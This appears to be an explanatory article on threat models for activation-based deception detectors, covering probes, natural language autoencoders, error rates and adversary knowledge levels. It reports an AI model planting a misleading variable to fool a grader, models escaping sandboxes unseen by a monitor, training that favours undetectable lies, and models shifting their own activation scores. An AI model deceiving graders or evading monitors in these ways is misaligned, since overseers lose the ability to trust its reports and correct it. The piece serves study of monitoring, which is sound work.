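# Threat models for activation-based deception detectors when the adversary knows about the monitor

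## What does an internal monitor read, and how is it scored?

An activation-based deception detector estimates whether a language model is lying from its activations, the numbers the model computes internally while it writes. It is one kind of monitor, a system that scores a model's behaviour or internal state and flags whatever exceeds a threshold. Most monitors in use read text. Typically, one language model reviews another model's actions and often its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. Activations are attractive to monitor because what a model writes can differ from what its internal computation indicates.

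How much trust such a detector deserves depends on the threat it faces. The model may do nothing to disturb the detector, it may know that its internals are monitored, or its training may have rewarded it for passing the check. An attacker with copies of both the model and the detector can search directly for blind spots. A detector that deserves some trust in the easiest of these cases may deserve none in the hardest.

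Developers want internal monitors partly because text is becoming weaker evidence. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests advanced models before their release. Its post *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties on which monitoring depends are weakening. Some are weakening faster than AISI expected, according to the technical report behind the post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026). A Chinese news account, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives some of the figures. Without any written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes; for earlier models the limit was about 6 minutes. In the weakest of AISI's simulated sandboxes (isolated environments that restrict what a model can reach),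 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempted escapes succeeded without alerting a monitor that saw only actions, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. That rate excludes the runs in which the model refused (64% of the total), and AISI was testing a pre-release version with its safeguards off.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) also links better pretraining to better reasoning without written steps, and predicts that models will become harder to monitor through their chain of thought as they scale. It names actions and activations as the other things a monitor can examine. Using a strong language model to review every step of another model's work takes a great deal of computing power, and *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) presents small classifiers on activations as a substitute that needs far less. These are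 reasons to try internal monitors, but they don't show that such monitors work.

### Activations and the residual stream

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a post for general readers, describes a model as taking in words, turning them into long lists of numbers, and producing words. The numbers are the activations.

In more detail, a language model first cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, an ordered list of numbers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, this vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the vector, computes something from it and from the vectors of earlier tokens, and adds the result back in:

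h(next layer) = h(this layer) + what this layer computes

Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Layers only add to it, so whatever an early layer writes stays available to later ones unless a layer in between cancels it. After the last layer, the model converts the total into probabilities for the next token. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta that appears in many deception studies, has 80 layers and 8,192 numbers in each vector, so a single token produces about 655,000 numbers in the residual stream. These numbers are unlabeled, so a detector has to learn from examples which pattern among them goes with lying.

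### The linear probe

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations to detect one property. The simplest is the linear probe. It takes the residual-stream vector h at one layer and one token, multiplies each entry by a weight, adds the products together and adds a constant:

s = w·h + b

Suppose the vector had only three entries, h = (2, −1, 0.5), with weights w = (0.8, 0.3, −1) and constant b = −0.2. The score would be 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.6. A real probe does the same calculation with thousands of entries.

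The weights come from logistic regression. It converts each score s into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), so a score of 0.6 gives about 0.65. It then adjusts w and b to bring p as close as possible to 1 on the deceptive training examples and to 0 on the honest ones. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues tried two sets of examples. One paired instructions to be honest with instructions to deceive, and the other contained responses to simple role-playing scenarios. After training, the operator picks a threshold, and the monitor flags any case whose score exceeds it.

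The vector w is a direction in activation space, and the score measures how far h lies along it. Changing h at right angles to w does not change the score, so a linear probe cannot detect anything the model represents only in the thousands of remaining directions. This is harmless as long as lying moves h along w.

A probe also learns whatever separates the honest and deceptive training examples, which may include more than lying. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that their probe sometimes fires when deception is only the topic of conversation. If the deceptive examples ran longer than the honest ones, a probe could score length instead of deception. To prevent this kind of error, Hollinsworth and colleagues balanced their 163,016 training transcripts exactly between true and false, and controlled for length and number of messages.

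### From token scores to one verdict

Each token gets its own score, and a response may have hundreds of tokens, so the monitor needs a rule for combining the scores. Suppose a response has 200 tokens, and the lie occupies five consecutive tokens that score 4 while the rest score 0. The mean is only 0.1, so the lie barely affects the result. The maximum is 4, which preserves the signal from the lie, but using the maximum also means that a single stray token can cause a false alarm. If each honest token had a one in 1,000 chance of crossing the threshold by accident, and tokens were independent (which is not quite true), an honest response of 200 tokens would trigger an alarm 18% of the time. A compromise is to average over a sliding window of ten tokens and take the highest average, which is 2 in this example.

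An attention probe learns how to weight each token instead of using fixed weights. Its score is s = Σ aₜ(w·hₜ) + b, where the weights aₜ sum to 1 and depend on the activations, so the probe can give more weight to the few tokens that matter in a particular response.

Another way around the problem is to ask the model a question at the end and score only the answer. Hollinsworth and colleagues append a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?", fill in the model's reply themselves, once as "Yes." and once as "No.", and take the difference between the probe's scores on the two replies. Anything in the conversation that shifts both scores by the same amount cancels out. The method is also useful for agents, which are models that act through software tools. An agent that quietly copies a file has not asserted anything, but if it is then asked whether it did anything the user did not ask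 for, the reply "No." is a statement the probe can score.

### Monitors with more capacity

Researchers can expand a probe by adding parameters or by having it read more layers and tokens at once. Hollinsworth and colleagues compare four designs on activations from six layers, spread between 30% and 90% of the model's depth. Their linear design trains one probe per layer and averages the probes from the layers where training went well enough. The second design replaces each linear probe with a small neural network that has one hidden layer of 256 units. Such a network can detect combinations that no single direction captures, such as two features that matter only when they occur together.

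The other two designs read many tokens and all six layers together. One compresses each token's activations across layers into a short vector, then bases its score on the average of these vectors over the response and on how their entries vary together. The other, the "axial" probe, is a small transformer that attends first across tokens and then across layers. It makes the fewest assumptions about how a model might represent a lie, but it can also overfit its training data most easily, which is one reason the size and variety of that data matter so much.

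An anomaly detector can be built without examples of lying. It learns what activations look like in ordinary use and measures how far a new activation is from them. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance D, given by D² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ), where h is the new activation, μ is the mean of the ordinary activations and Σ is their covariance matrix. The distance gives more weight to deviations in directions where ordinary activations vary little. This method suits an operator who cannot say in advance what deception will look like. But it can also flag harmless inputs that are unusual, such as a rare language or an odd file format, and it misses lies that produce ordinary-looking activations.

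### Natural language autoencoders

Unlike the monitors described so far, which return a number, a natural language autoencoder returns a paragraph. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) builds one from two copies of the model under study, a verbalizer and a reconstructor. The verbalizer writes a description of a single activation vector, and the reconstructor tries to reproduce the vector from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for keeping the squared distance between the two vectors small. The idea is that a description must carry much of what was in the activation if the activation can be rebuilt from it. The paper's autoencoders score 0.6 to 0.8 on a scale where 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 is perfect reconstruction.

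One case from the testing of Claude Mythos Preview shows why an internal monitor is appealing. The model was told to finish a programming task without macros. It used one anyway and put a variable called "No_macro_used=True" at the top of the script. It didn't explain why in its output, but the autoencoder's descriptions referred to a grader and to the variable as a way to mislead it.

Adding a second model to grade the descriptions turns this into a monitor with a yes-or-no verdict. To find out whether Claude Opus 4.6 recognised that it was being tested, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from each response and counted the response as "aware" if the grader found this awareness in the description of any one of them. This happened in 4% of ordinary coding sessions. The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 test suites, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in its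 own text. On a test that tempts the model to commit blackmail, the method found less awareness than the model had expressed in writing, because responses ran to several thousand tokens and most of the 50 sampled tokens came from other passages.

The descriptions tend to get the general theme right, but their details are unreliable. They often make plainly false claims about the input, such as citing a quotation that appears nowhere in it. A claim that recurs over neighbouring tokens is more likely to be true. Good reconstruction does not guarantee that the descriptions are true. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post on the Alignment Forum, an autoencoder for a small open model started its training from entirely implausible statements. It reconstructed activations nearly as well as a normal one, even though 99.3% of its statements were implausible. A linear probe is much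 less likely to introduce false details, because it only computes a weighted sum.

These autoencoders also generate about 500 tokens of text for each activation they describe, which makes it impractical to describe every activation in a transcript longer than roughly ten thousand tokens. For now they suit an investigator with a suspicious transcript better than an operator who has to screen all traffic.

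### What counts as a lie

Anyone training or testing these monitors has to decide which examples are deceptive. In ordinary usage, deception involves an intention to mislead, which is hard to establish even in people. Hollinsworth and colleagues use a narrower concept, the knowing falsehood. A transcript contains one if the model's final response asserts at least one statement that the model believes to be false, given everything that came before. This definition excludes silence and misleading statements that the model believes are true, but it includes true statements that the model believes are false. Written reasoning counts as part of what came before, so a falsehood that appears only there does not qualify.

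The weight now rests on "believes", and the definition accepts any one of three tests:

1. Contextual evidence. The conversation contains clear evidence for a statement. If a tool reports that a program failed its checks and the model tells the user that it passed, the model has stated a knowing falsehood.
2. Neutral elicitation. The model gives one answer when nothing pushes it, and the opposite once a pressure or incentive is present. In one experiment the researchers kept only multiple-choice questions that a model answered identically ten times out of ten, then added a hint that pointed to another answer.
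3. Training-instilled belief. The model performs well on training material that it could not have mastered without taking the statement to be true.

A falsehood that passes the first test is *contextual*, meaning that anyone with the transcript can spot it. The rest are *introspective* and can't be identified from the transcript alone. For example, suppose researchers train a hidden goal into one of two models, and both deny having it in the same words. Only the model with the goal is lying, but a reader can't tell from the text which one that is. An internal monitor could detect such lies where a text monitor cannot. The probes of Hollinsworth and colleagues often do catch introspective falsehoods, even though they were trained on contextual ones.

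Each test relies on an assumption that may not hold. The first assumes that the model took in the evidence in front of it, which is reasonable for a capable model but not for a weak one. The second assumes that the pressure changed what the model said but not what it believed, though a hint can also persuade the model. The third makes the most delicate assumption, that a model trained to say something false still believes the truth. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, point out that a model trained to call the sky green may come to believe it, or may have acquired a reflex with no belief behind it. They surveyed seven families of model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to show a behaviour of concern, and found limited evidence that these models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. The testing is also circular, because proving that a model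 believes the opposite of what it says already requires detecting a lie. The test set therefore can't include a model whose lies show up nowhere.

### Counting the errors

At a given threshold, a monitor can miss cases labeled deceptive or flag cases labeled honest. Recall, or the true positive rate, is the share of deceptive cases it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of honest cases it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates or leaves them unchanged, so a recall figure means little without the false positive rate at the same threshold.

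Balanced accuracy is the mean of recall and the share of honest cases the monitor doesn't flag. A monitor with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate scores 97%. A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores 50%. Plain accuracy would give a monitor that flags nothing a score near 100% when lies are rare.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive case scores above a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A monitor with a high AUROC can still be useless at the threshold an operator needs. Suppose that 5% of honest responses score above every lie and the other 95% score below every lie. The AUROC is 0.95, but an operator who can tolerate only 1% false positives has to set the threshold among the scores of that top 5%. Every lie scores below it, so the monitor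 catches none.

The false positive rate also depends on which honest cases are used to measure it. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues set their threshold so that the probe flagged 1% of ordinary chat unrelated to deception, and reported that it caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses. A service whose users often discuss fraud should expect a false positive rate above 1%. When Cooney and colleagues replicated the work, they found a discrepancy in the released code that sets the threshold. With the correction, the share of deceptive responses caught dropped to 73.2%.

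Even with the more favorable figures, 95% recall at a 1% false positive rate, fewer than one in a hundred alarms would be real if 100 of a million responses were deceptive. The monitor would flag 95 of the deceptive responses and 9,999 of the 999,900 honest ones. At 73.2% recall, it would catch about 73 deceptive responses and still raise 9,999 false alarms. For half the alarms to be real at 95% recall, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500.

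Only five of the 989,906 unflagged responses are lies, or about one in 198,000. This rate is low mostly because lies were rare to begin with, at one in 10,000 responses. The monitor lowered that starting rate about twentyfold among the responses it left unflagged.

An operator can send the 10,094 flagged responses to a second, more expensive monitor. If it has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent of the first monitor's, about 90 real lies and 100 false alarms remain, which a few people could read in a day or two. Independence is a strong assumption, because if both monitors react to talk of fraud, the second will also flag most of the first one's false alarms.

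## What can the adversary know, and what can it change?

These error rates hold only while the lies told in deployment resemble those in the test set. An adversary that knows about the monitor may tell other kinds of lies, and then 95% recall on the test set predicts little about recall in deployment. How far recall drops depends on who the adversary is, what it knows and what it can do with that knowledge.

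Security researchers use a threat model to specify what the adversary can know and change. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) ask researchers to give a threat model for every defence, stating the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities, with reasonable limits on the capabilities. They argue that without one, a claim is usually either impossible to refute or trivially false. For example, nobody can refute "this monitor is robust" if the developer can dismiss each failure as out of scope.

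An adversary usually wants the model to lie while scoring below the monitor's threshold. If the model lowers its score by giving up the lie, the monitor has prevented the deception. Carlini and colleagues similarly argue that disguised malware counts as a success only if it still does its damage. An adversary could also try to cause false alarms, which would make real lies harder for reviewers to find. Raising the false positive rate from 1% to 5% would increase false alarms from about 10,000 to about 50,000 per million responses.

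The limits on what an adversary can do matter as much as its goal, because an adversary that can edit the monitor's code or delete its alerts doesn't need to disguise anything. The levels defined below leave out this kind of tampering, which is a problem for ordinary computer security.

Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, give a compact threat model for image classifiers. The adversary aims to make the classifier output a wrong label. It knows the classifier's architecture, parameters, gradients and defence. It can change the image by up to a fixed size ε, but it cannot change the training data, the training procedure or the parameters. A counterpart for a deception monitor, stated specifically enough for someone else to test, might read: "The adversary is a deployed model whose goal is to deny having copied a file. It knows that a linear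 probe reads its residual stream, but it has no access to the probe's weights or scores. It can choose its words but cannot change its own parameters. It succeeds if the denial scores below the threshold that flags 1% of ordinary chat."

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in physical systems, notes that attack success rates from different threat models should not be ranked together. The same applies to the miss rates of deception monitors. A monitor that misses 5% of the lies told by models with no information about it is not necessarily better than one that misses 30% of the lies told by an attacker with full access.

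### Assume that the enemy knows the system

A standard principle in cryptography is that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. This is the modern form of Kerckhoffs's principle, one of six that Auguste Kerckhoffs published for military ciphers in 1883. Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, lists all six in English. The original version requires that the system work without secrecy, so that the enemy can steal it without causing trouble. Another of the six requires keys that are easy to remember and change.

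In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), Claude Shannon defended the assumption that the enemy knows the system in use as "pessimistic and hence safe, but in the long run realistic". When the enemy does not yet know the system, Shannon treated the choice of system as part of the key. By this measure, an adversary that has to guess which of eight published monitor designs an operator runs faces a key of only three bits, which is little protection. A simple substitution cipher, which swaps each letter of the alphabet for another, has a key of about 88 bits, yet Shannon estimated that roughly 30 letters of intercepted text are enough to determine the solution.

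Carlini and colleagues apply the principle to machine learning. They allow a defender to keep a small secret if it is easy to replace after a leak and if an adversary who queries the system cannot extract it. A random number drawn afresh for each input qualifies, but a fixed random vector added to every output does not, because anyone who knows the original output can recover the vector by subtraction. It isn't obvious whether a probe's weights would qualify.

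### How machine learning classifies attackers

Much of the vocabulary for attackers comes from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a classifier err. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined detectors for such inputs and distinguished three adversaries. A zero-knowledge adversary attacks the classifier without knowing about the detector. A limited-knowledge adversary knows the type of detector and how its developers trained it, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data. A perfect-knowledge adversary also has the detector's parameters.

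Passing the zero-knowledge test is weak evidence that a detector is robust. Carlini and Wagner's 2017 paper used the zero-knowledge adversary only to show that some detectors failed even against it, but other researchers later cited the paper as a reason to test against nothing stronger. Carlini and colleagues call the test an absolute bare minimum, and report that Carlini and Wagner regret not saying so explicitly.

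The more common terms are white-box, for full knowledge of the system; gray-box, for partial knowledge; and black-box, for little or no knowledge beyond the ability to send inputs and see outputs. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses these terms for knowledge and treats capabilities separately. It lists six for predictive systems such as classifiers: control over the training data, the model's parameters, the test inputs or the source code; query access; and a limit on whether the attacker can choose training labels. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) adds a "no-box" attacker, who has no access at all, and counts the computing effort an attack needs.

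The most useful part of these schemes for deception monitors is the distinction between what the adversary knows and what it can do. The rest fits less well, because the adversary in these schemes is mostly a person attacking a model. For a deception monitor, the adversary may also be the monitored model itself or the procedure that trained it.

### A user, a training process, or the model itself

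The adversary may be an outside user who wants a model to deceive a third party, for instance in a scam conversation, without setting off an alert. It may also be a stranger who plants instructions in a web page that an agent will later read. Through a company's interface, such people control only text, though they can open many accounts and compare results. If the model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its parameters, they also control the weights of their own copy. They can run that copy without the monitor, so the operator's main concern is that they will use it to prepare an attack on the hosted service.

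A training process can work against a monitor without anyone wanting it to. Suppose that a model in training writes reports on its own programming work. At the start, 98% of the reports are honest, 1% contain a kind of lie that the monitor flags nine times in ten, and 1% contain a kind that it flags only one time in ten. A lie earns a reward of 1 if it escapes the monitor and 0 if it does not. An honest report earns 0.5 on average, because the work has often failed. The average rewards are then:

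- honest report: 0.5
- lie that the monitor usually flags: 0.1
- lie that the monitor usually misses: 0.9

Suppose each round of training multiplies the frequency of every behaviour by its average reward, then rescales the frequencies to add up to 100%. The ratio of lies that the monitor usually misses to honest reports then grows by a factor of 1.8 per round. After eight rounds, these lies outnumber the honest reports, and recall has fallen from 50% to 10% even though the monitor has not changed. Real training adjusts parameters instead of copying whole behaviours, so the numbers are only an illustration, but real training also makes rewarded behaviour more frequent.

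For this process to occur, it is enough that some lies are easier to detect than others and that the reward depends on detection. Nothing in the process has to understand the monitor or intend to avoid it. The survey *AI Deception* (Chen, Fang et al., 2025) defines deception without reference to intention, by whether a system's signals produce false beliefs that benefit the system. It also describes measures against deception as selection pressures that favour more covert forms.

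The strength of that pressure depends on the training. In *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI argues that typical reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, puts much less pressure on internal features than on outputs. It also argues that a model can't easily suppress representations that its other abilities depend on. This is a reason to expect the drift to be slow when the reward does not depend on the monitor. There is less reason to expect slow drift when developers add the monitor's verdict to the reward, or train twenty versions of a model and keep the one with the fewest alerts.

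The remaining adversary is a model that pursues a goal of its own. The FAR.AI essay describes a model that becomes deceptively misaligned, deceives its evaluators, and then does harm once deployed, for example by poisoning the training data of later models. Such a model usually cannot edit its own parameters and may carry little memory between conversations, but it is the only adversary that could try to change its activations from within while it writes. Its strength is also the hardest to measure. Cooney and colleagues note that researchers have no real examples of highly capable misaligned models, so every experiment uses a substitute.

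### Five levels of knowledge

The levels in this table rank adversaries by what they know about the monitor. The last column gives the nearest class from the older schemes.

| Level | What the adversary has | Example | Nearest older class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, unaware | Nothing in the model or its training works against the monitor | A model lies because a user told it to, and makes no attempt to avoid detection | Zero-knowledge |
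| 1, aware | It knows that someone may read its activations, but not how | The model's instructions mention internal monitoring | None; between zero and limited knowledge |
| 2, informed | It also knows facts about the monitor, such as its type, training data or weak points | The model has learned from a paper which probe the operator uses and where it fails | Limited-knowledge, gray-box |
| 3, feedback | The adversary, or the process that trains it, receives scores or verdicts | Training lowers the reward whenever the monitor raises an alarm | Black-box with query access |
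| 4, full access | It has the parameters of model and monitor and can compute gradients through both | An attacker holds copies of an open-weight model and its published probe | Perfect-knowledge, white-box |

A single gradient shows how the monitor's score would change if each adjustable number rose slightly. Level 4 is much stronger than the other levels because the adversary no longer has to guess which changes will help.

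An adversary can fit a higher level without fitting the ones below it. The training process in the example above is at Level 3 but doesn't fit Level 1 or Level 2, because it has verdicts but no facts about where they come from. A model that has read about probes but does nothing about them is still at Level 0. When an adversary fits several descriptions, it belongs at the highest of those levels.

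The amount of information revealed at Level 3 also varies widely. If a monitor flags 1% of cases, a single verdict carries only about 0.08 bits on average, because the answer is nearly always "not flagged". A whole-number score from 0 to 100 can carry up to 6.7 bits. An operator who has to return something can therefore reveal much less by returning verdicts instead of scores, though millions of verdicts collected during a training run still reveal a good deal.

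A model can learn about the monitor by several routes, most obviously from published research. *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* (Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading developers already use activation probes as safeguards and have described them in public papers. A model trained on such papers may know the common probe designs, the layers they read and the cases they miss. Companies can filter the papers out of the training data, but discussion of them spreads to summaries, forum posts and code.

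A model may also learn about the monitor from its system prompt, the text that an operator places before every conversation, if the prompt mentions monitoring as a deterrent. An agent that works inside a company's code may come across the monitoring software itself.

The model can also infer the monitor's verdict from the visible consequences of an alarm. If a conversation stops mid-answer, or a reviewer asks a pointed question right after a lie, the situation moves from Level 1 or 2 to Level 3. A reviewer who acts a week later reveals nothing in that conversation, but a later model can still learn the outcome if the company trains on records that show which conversations its reviewers stopped.

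An operator therefore can't safely assume that a model trained on recent text is ignorant of activation monitoring. Level 0 can still be the right description of such a model, but only if the model isn't trying to hide anything.

### What the adversary can change

The second axis is means. An adversary can change the text, the activations behind a given text, or the weights.

Users and models can both change the activations by changing the text. A lie can be short or long, blunt or hedged, and each version may score differently. A model may also be able to change the activations behind a given text by writing the same words but processing them differently, somewhat as a person can recite a poem while thinking about something else. Kowalski and colleagues call this "write" access to the activation space, as opposed to the "read" access that a model would need to report on its internal states.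 They tested 25 open-weight models, and most could do this to some degree when instructed to, without extra training. None of NIST's six capabilities resembles write access, since an ordinary image classifier cannot follow an instruction about how to process an image.

Changing the weights gives an adversary the most control, because it can alter how the model represents a lie. Training processes and people who fine-tune an open-weight model can change the weights, but a deployed model normally can't.

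*Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (Baldelli, Kozierok et al., 2026) shows how much a model's means of changing its activations matter when the feedback stays the same. The researchers asked models to raise or lower a score computed from the models' own activations, and told them the score after every turn. Most of the 42 scores were chosen to have no obvious relation to the meaning of the text. The scores were scaled so that 100 points separate the 1st and 99th percentiles of a reference set of sentences.

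When the models could write their own sentences, Gemma-4-31B moved its scores by 24 points after 20 turns and Qwen3.5-27B by 11, compared with control sessions that showed random scores. The other three models barely moved theirs. Baldelli and colleagues then held the sentence constant, so that a model could influence the score only through how it processed the words. After 30 turns, the gap between sessions with instructions to raise the score and those with instructions to lower it was 1.8 points for Qwen3.5-27B and 0.4 for Gemma-4-31B. Seven of the ten models in this part showed no control over their scores.

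All of these models were at Level 3, but those that could choose the text influenced the scores far more. Extra knowledge mattered much less. When the sentence was fixed, explaining how the score worked did not change the effect in Qwen3.5-27B. The large effects also did not require a model to have special access to its own activations. A different model that wrote the sentences and saw the scores shifted them about as much as a model of similar skill shifted its own scores. An outside user with the same feedback might be able to do the same.

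Some of these scores measured things other than deception, and moving an arbitrary score is easier than hiding a lie, because the sentence can be about anything. When Baldelli and colleagues used monitors for deception and five other concepts, again with fixed sentences, no model on average lowered the scores as instructed. Without written reasoning, they found control only in Qwen3.5-27B, which raised the scores by about a point. The models had between 9 and 32 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about the largest models.

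Operators should ask who chooses the words that the monitor scores. When the operator supplies the reply to a follow-up question, as Hollinsworth and colleagues do, the model doesn't choose those words. But it still chooses everything it wrote earlier in the conversation, and the activations on the reply also reflect that earlier text.

### Three strengths of assurance

Even with the adversary fully specified, "the monitor works" can mean three different things.

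The weakest is an average over a test set. If a monitor flags 95 of 100 lies, its recall on lies drawn in the same way is probably close to 95%, but this doesn't measure its recall on the lies that are easiest to hide. Jung and Szyller show how much average and worst-case results can differ for image classifiers. Against one standard defence, their attack succeeded on 37% of ordinary images and on 91% of the cases they had planted and built to be weak. The 91% is therefore not a failure rate for normal use, but an adversary also looks for weak cases. Testing more cases at random does not solve the problem. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion inputs, where a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure.

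A stronger assurance covers the worst case within stated bounds. It says that no change the adversary is allowed to make will get a given lie past the monitor. For a linear probe this is easy to calculate if the bound is on the activations themselves. A change δ to the activation vector moves the score by w·δ, which is never larger than the length of w times the length of δ. A lie with score s above the threshold t therefore stays above it under every change shorter than

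(s − t) / ‖w‖

where ‖w‖ is the length of w. In the earlier example with three entries, the score was 0.6 and the weights (0.8, 0.3, −1) have length 1.32. With a threshold of 0, no change shorter than 0.46 can hide the lie, and that is about a fifth of the length of the activation vector.

The calculation is exact, but it helps only if the adversary has to stay within the bound. Rewording a sentence may move the activations much further, and retraining the model is not limited in this way. For more complicated monitors, the worst case usually takes too much computation to find exactly, so researchers search for it with the best available attacks. A failed search is evidence of robustness but not proof. Jung and Szyller point out that one counterexample refutes a certified bound, whereas a measured average already allows for some failures.

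An unconditional assurance, the strongest kind, holds whatever the adversary knows and however much computing power it has. Shannon proved that this is possible for secret messages. Under what he called perfect secrecy, an enemy who intercepts an encrypted message learns nothing about its content, even with unlimited time. This requires at least as many possible keys as possible messages, and the key must stay secret. Vassilev and colleagues state that no proofs of this kind exist for widely used machine learning algorithms, and that mathematical results showing limits on common defences have begun to appear.

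Testing a monitor against a Level 4 attacker does not by itself provide strong assurance, because the result is still an average over test cases. How much assurance an operator needs depends on the use. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope for lie detectors, that they will be one useful auditing tool among many, from a strong hope, that they will support claims such as "this model does not believe it has this goal, with at least 95% probability". A good average can be enough for the weak hope but not for the strong one, which concerns one particular model. A monitor with 95% recall across test cases could still miss every lie that model tells. Cooney and colleagues judge the strong hope well out of reach of current methods, even though they did not put the detectors under any adversarial pressure.

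## How reliable are deception detectors when nothing works against them?

A monitor's recall at Level 0, where nothing works against it, is the baseline for all the other levels, because a successful adversary can only lower recall. This baseline varies widely with the kind of lie, the monitored model and how researchers set the threshold.

### Apollo's probes and their threshold

Much of the later work builds on the linear probes that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. They tested the probes on scenarios in which Llama 3.3 70B deceived someone, for instance by concealing insider trading or deliberately doing badly on a safety evaluation. They reported AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 across the tests and recall of 95% to 99%, but judged this performance too weak for a robust defence.

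In one of the two training sets behind these results, the model reads each factual statement twice, once under an instruction to be honest and once under an instruction to be dishonest. According to Cooney and colleagues, who rebuilt the probe, the statement is cut off five words before its end, and the probe learns from the last five tokens before the cut. The statement's wording is identical in both versions, so the probe can't tell them apart by vocabulary or length, but no example contains a finished lie. The probe learns how an instruction to deceive changes the activations, in the hope that real lies change them similarly. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) reports that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues took this set almost unchanged from earlier work, replacing "untruthful" with "dishonest" in the instructions.

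The correction lowered recall on the role-playing test set from 96% to 73.2%. The paper's procedure averages the scores within each response, then sets the threshold that 1% of ordinary responses exceed. The released code instead pooled the tokens of all responses and set the threshold that 1% of tokens exceed. Suppose 980 of 1,000 ordinary responses have 200 tokens each, all scoring 0, while the other 20 have five tokens each and average between 2 and 4. Only 100 of the 196,100 tokens score above 0, so the pooled threshold is 0 and the monitor flags all 20 short responses, twice as many as intended. To flag only ten, the threshold has to rise to about 3, and the monitor then misses lies that score between 0 and 3.

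The correction leaves AUROC unchanged, but recall is much less stable. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues noted that a small change, such as reading a different layer, can alter it considerably. An operator who adopts a published probe should expect to recalibrate the threshold on the service's own traffic and not count on the published recall.

### Lies told on instruction

The Apollo results come from one old model. In a study published in June 2026, Cooney and colleagues examined how detection varies across 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Their test has about 5,000 samples built from trivia questions. Each question appears once with a system prompt that encourages honesty and once with a prompt that gives the model a reason to lie, such as pressure, a role to play or a direct order. Half of the lying prompts also tell the model to stick to its lie if challenged.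 The researchers kept a question only if the model answered it correctly without being encouraged to be honest or to lie.

Cooney and colleagues compared four detectors:

- The Apollo probe, which they retrained for each model, averages its scores over the response.
- The Did-You-Lie probe uses a follow-up question, "did you lie in the last message?", and scores the activations on the model's yes or no.
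- The unrelated-questions classifier uses no activations. After the response, the researchers ask 50 yes-or-no questions that have nothing to do with it, and the classifier looks for a pattern in the probabilities the model gives to "yes" and "no".
- The judge is another language model, GPT-5.5 Pro. It reads the transcript, including the written reasoning but not the system prompt, and rates its confidence that the model lied from 0 to 10. A rating of 8 or more counts as an alarm.

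All four detectors tended to work better on more capable models. The rank correlation between detection and capability ranged from 0.41 to 0.71, where 1 means the two rankings match exactly. This is encouraging because many of the most worrying scenarios involve very capable models.

Median balanced accuracy is less encouraging, at 0.84 for the Apollo probe, 0.82 for the Did-You-Lie probe and 0.81 for the unrelated-questions classifier. If the false positive rate stayed at its 1% target, 0.84 would correspond to 69% recall, so the probe would miss about three lies in ten. The trend is also a poor guide to any particular model. On Gemma 4 31B, the Apollo probe reached 0.95 and the Did-You-Lie probe only 0.68. On Kimi K2.6, which had the highest capability score in the study, they reached 0.84 and 0.73.

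The judge usually did better than the probes when it could read a model's written reasoning, and it scored 0.95 or more on most models that provided it. It scored only 0.52 to 0.60 on four older models that don't write out their reasoning. On one of them, Llama 3.3 70B, the judge scored 0.53 and the Apollo probe scored 0.84. The conditions favoured the judge, because nobody had told the models to keep their lies out of their reasoning.

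Some of the measured errors may not be errors, because a model playing a role may temporarily adopt the role's beliefs. Its false answer then isn't a lie under Cooney and colleagues' definition. They therefore treat the test mainly as a way to compare detectors.

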